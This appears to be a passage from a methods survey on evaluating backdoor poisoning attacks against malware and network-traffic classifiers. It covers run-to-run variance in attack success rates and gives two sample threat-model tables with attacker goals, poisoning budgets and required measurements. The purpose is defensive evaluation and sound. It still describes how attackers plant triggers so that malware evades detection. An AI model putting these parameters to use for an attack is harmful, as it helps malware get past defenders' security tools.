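Backdoor results can change a lot from run to run. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* reports an ASR of 77.7% for the rarest values on the 2018 data, with a standard deviation of 14.5 points over three runs. The standard 95% confidence interval for the average is

77.7 ± 4.30 × 14.5 / √3 = 77.7 ± 36

so it extends from about 42% to beyond 100%. The factor of 4.30 is so large because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread.

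An average ASR can also be far from the result of any single run. In the network study, the ASRs tended to fall into two groups. Five runs with ASRs of 95%, 94%, 93%, 12% and 10%, for example, would average 61%. Plotting every run would show both groups. An attacker who can test triggers on a surrogate would discard the weak ones, so the upper group may describe the threat better than the average does.

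The spread of results also depends on what changes between runs. Yang and colleagues trained each backdoored model five times with the same trigger, so their spread reflects randomness in training but not in the search for a trigger. In the network study, the trigger could change too. The malware study repeated its attack 50 times on PDF documents and ten times on Android apps, which shows the variation much more clearly.

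The number of test samples also limits precision. The network study measures the ASR on 200 randomly chosen data points for botnet traffic and 80 for application traffic. With 200 points, an ASR of 70% has a margin of about six percentage points either way from sampling error alone. There is so little chat and video data that poisoning 0.1% of the training set means poisoning a single data point.

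### A specification for an antivirus vendor

The following threat model is for a company that trains a classifier of Windows programs on a public feed. The numbers are examples that each company would replace with its own.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Get one malware family past the classifier, whether or not the trigger also protects other malware |
| Access and labels | Uploads programs to the feed; antivirus products determine the labels |
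| Knowledge | Public feature sets and a surrogate model, but not the company's own feature list |
| Possible changes | Only those that leave a program working |
| Budget | 30, 300 or 3,000 poisoned programs among 10 million, or 0.0003%, 0.003% or 0.03% |
| Defender's goal | Lowest possible ASR with an FPR of at most 0.01% and a detection rate of at least 90% |
| Defender's resources | All the training data, 5,000 verified programs and enough computing power to train 20 models a month |
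| Adaptive attacker | Knows the defence and its settings, but not the verified programs |

The evaluation needs these measurements:

- The number of programs the attacker prepares, and how many still work, receive a benign label and remain after the defender cleans the data.
- The ASR for the attacker's family and for other malware, using altered programs that the evaluators have run to confirm that they still work.
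- The share of the same triggered programs that pass a clean model at the same FPR.
- The FPR and the detection rate with and without the defence, on programs newer than the training data. The test needs at least a million benign programs, so that an FPR of 0.01% corresponds to 100 false positives.
- The ASR after each of the next three monthly updates if the attacker uploads nothing more.
- The result of every run, with at least ten runs and a new trigger for each.

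The company should also repeat the test with a feature list the attacker does not know, because most published attacks assume the attacker knows the features.

### A specification for a network operator

An organisation that trains a classifier on its own traffic faces an attacker with different abilities. This example assumes the classifier examines about a million benign data points a week.

| Item | Specification |
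|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Let one infected laptop communicate with its controller for a day without causing an alert |
| Access and labels | Adds connections from that laptop; analysts label traffic using a list of known infected machines |
| Knowledge | The classifier summarises Zeek logs in 30-second groups, but the attacker does not know which statistics it uses |
| Attacker's data | Traffic the laptop could observe before training began |
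| Budget | 1,000 poisoned data points among a million, or 0.1%, with at most 20 added connections in each |
| Defender's goal | Fewest undetected infections with at most 50 false alerts a week, or an FPR of 0.005% |
| Defender's resources | Unverified logs, no trusted clean set and enough computing power to train several hundred small models |
| Adaptive attacker | Knows how the operator cleans the data, but cannot see the other machines' traffic |

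The operator would need to measure:

- How many of the planned data points contain the complete trigger when the laptop makes the connections on a live test network.
- The ASR per data point and the share of simulated infections that cause no alert in a day.
- Both rates for a clean model, since the added connections may hide the malicious traffic without any poisoning.
- False alerts per week and detection of ordinary botnet traffic in later weeks, with the natural ratio of benign to malicious traffic.
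- The loss of detection for rare but legitimate services after the defence discards data.
- The ASR if analysts discover the infection before the next retraining and relabel the laptop's earlier traffic as malicious.
- The same results on a second network, with the defence's settings unchanged.
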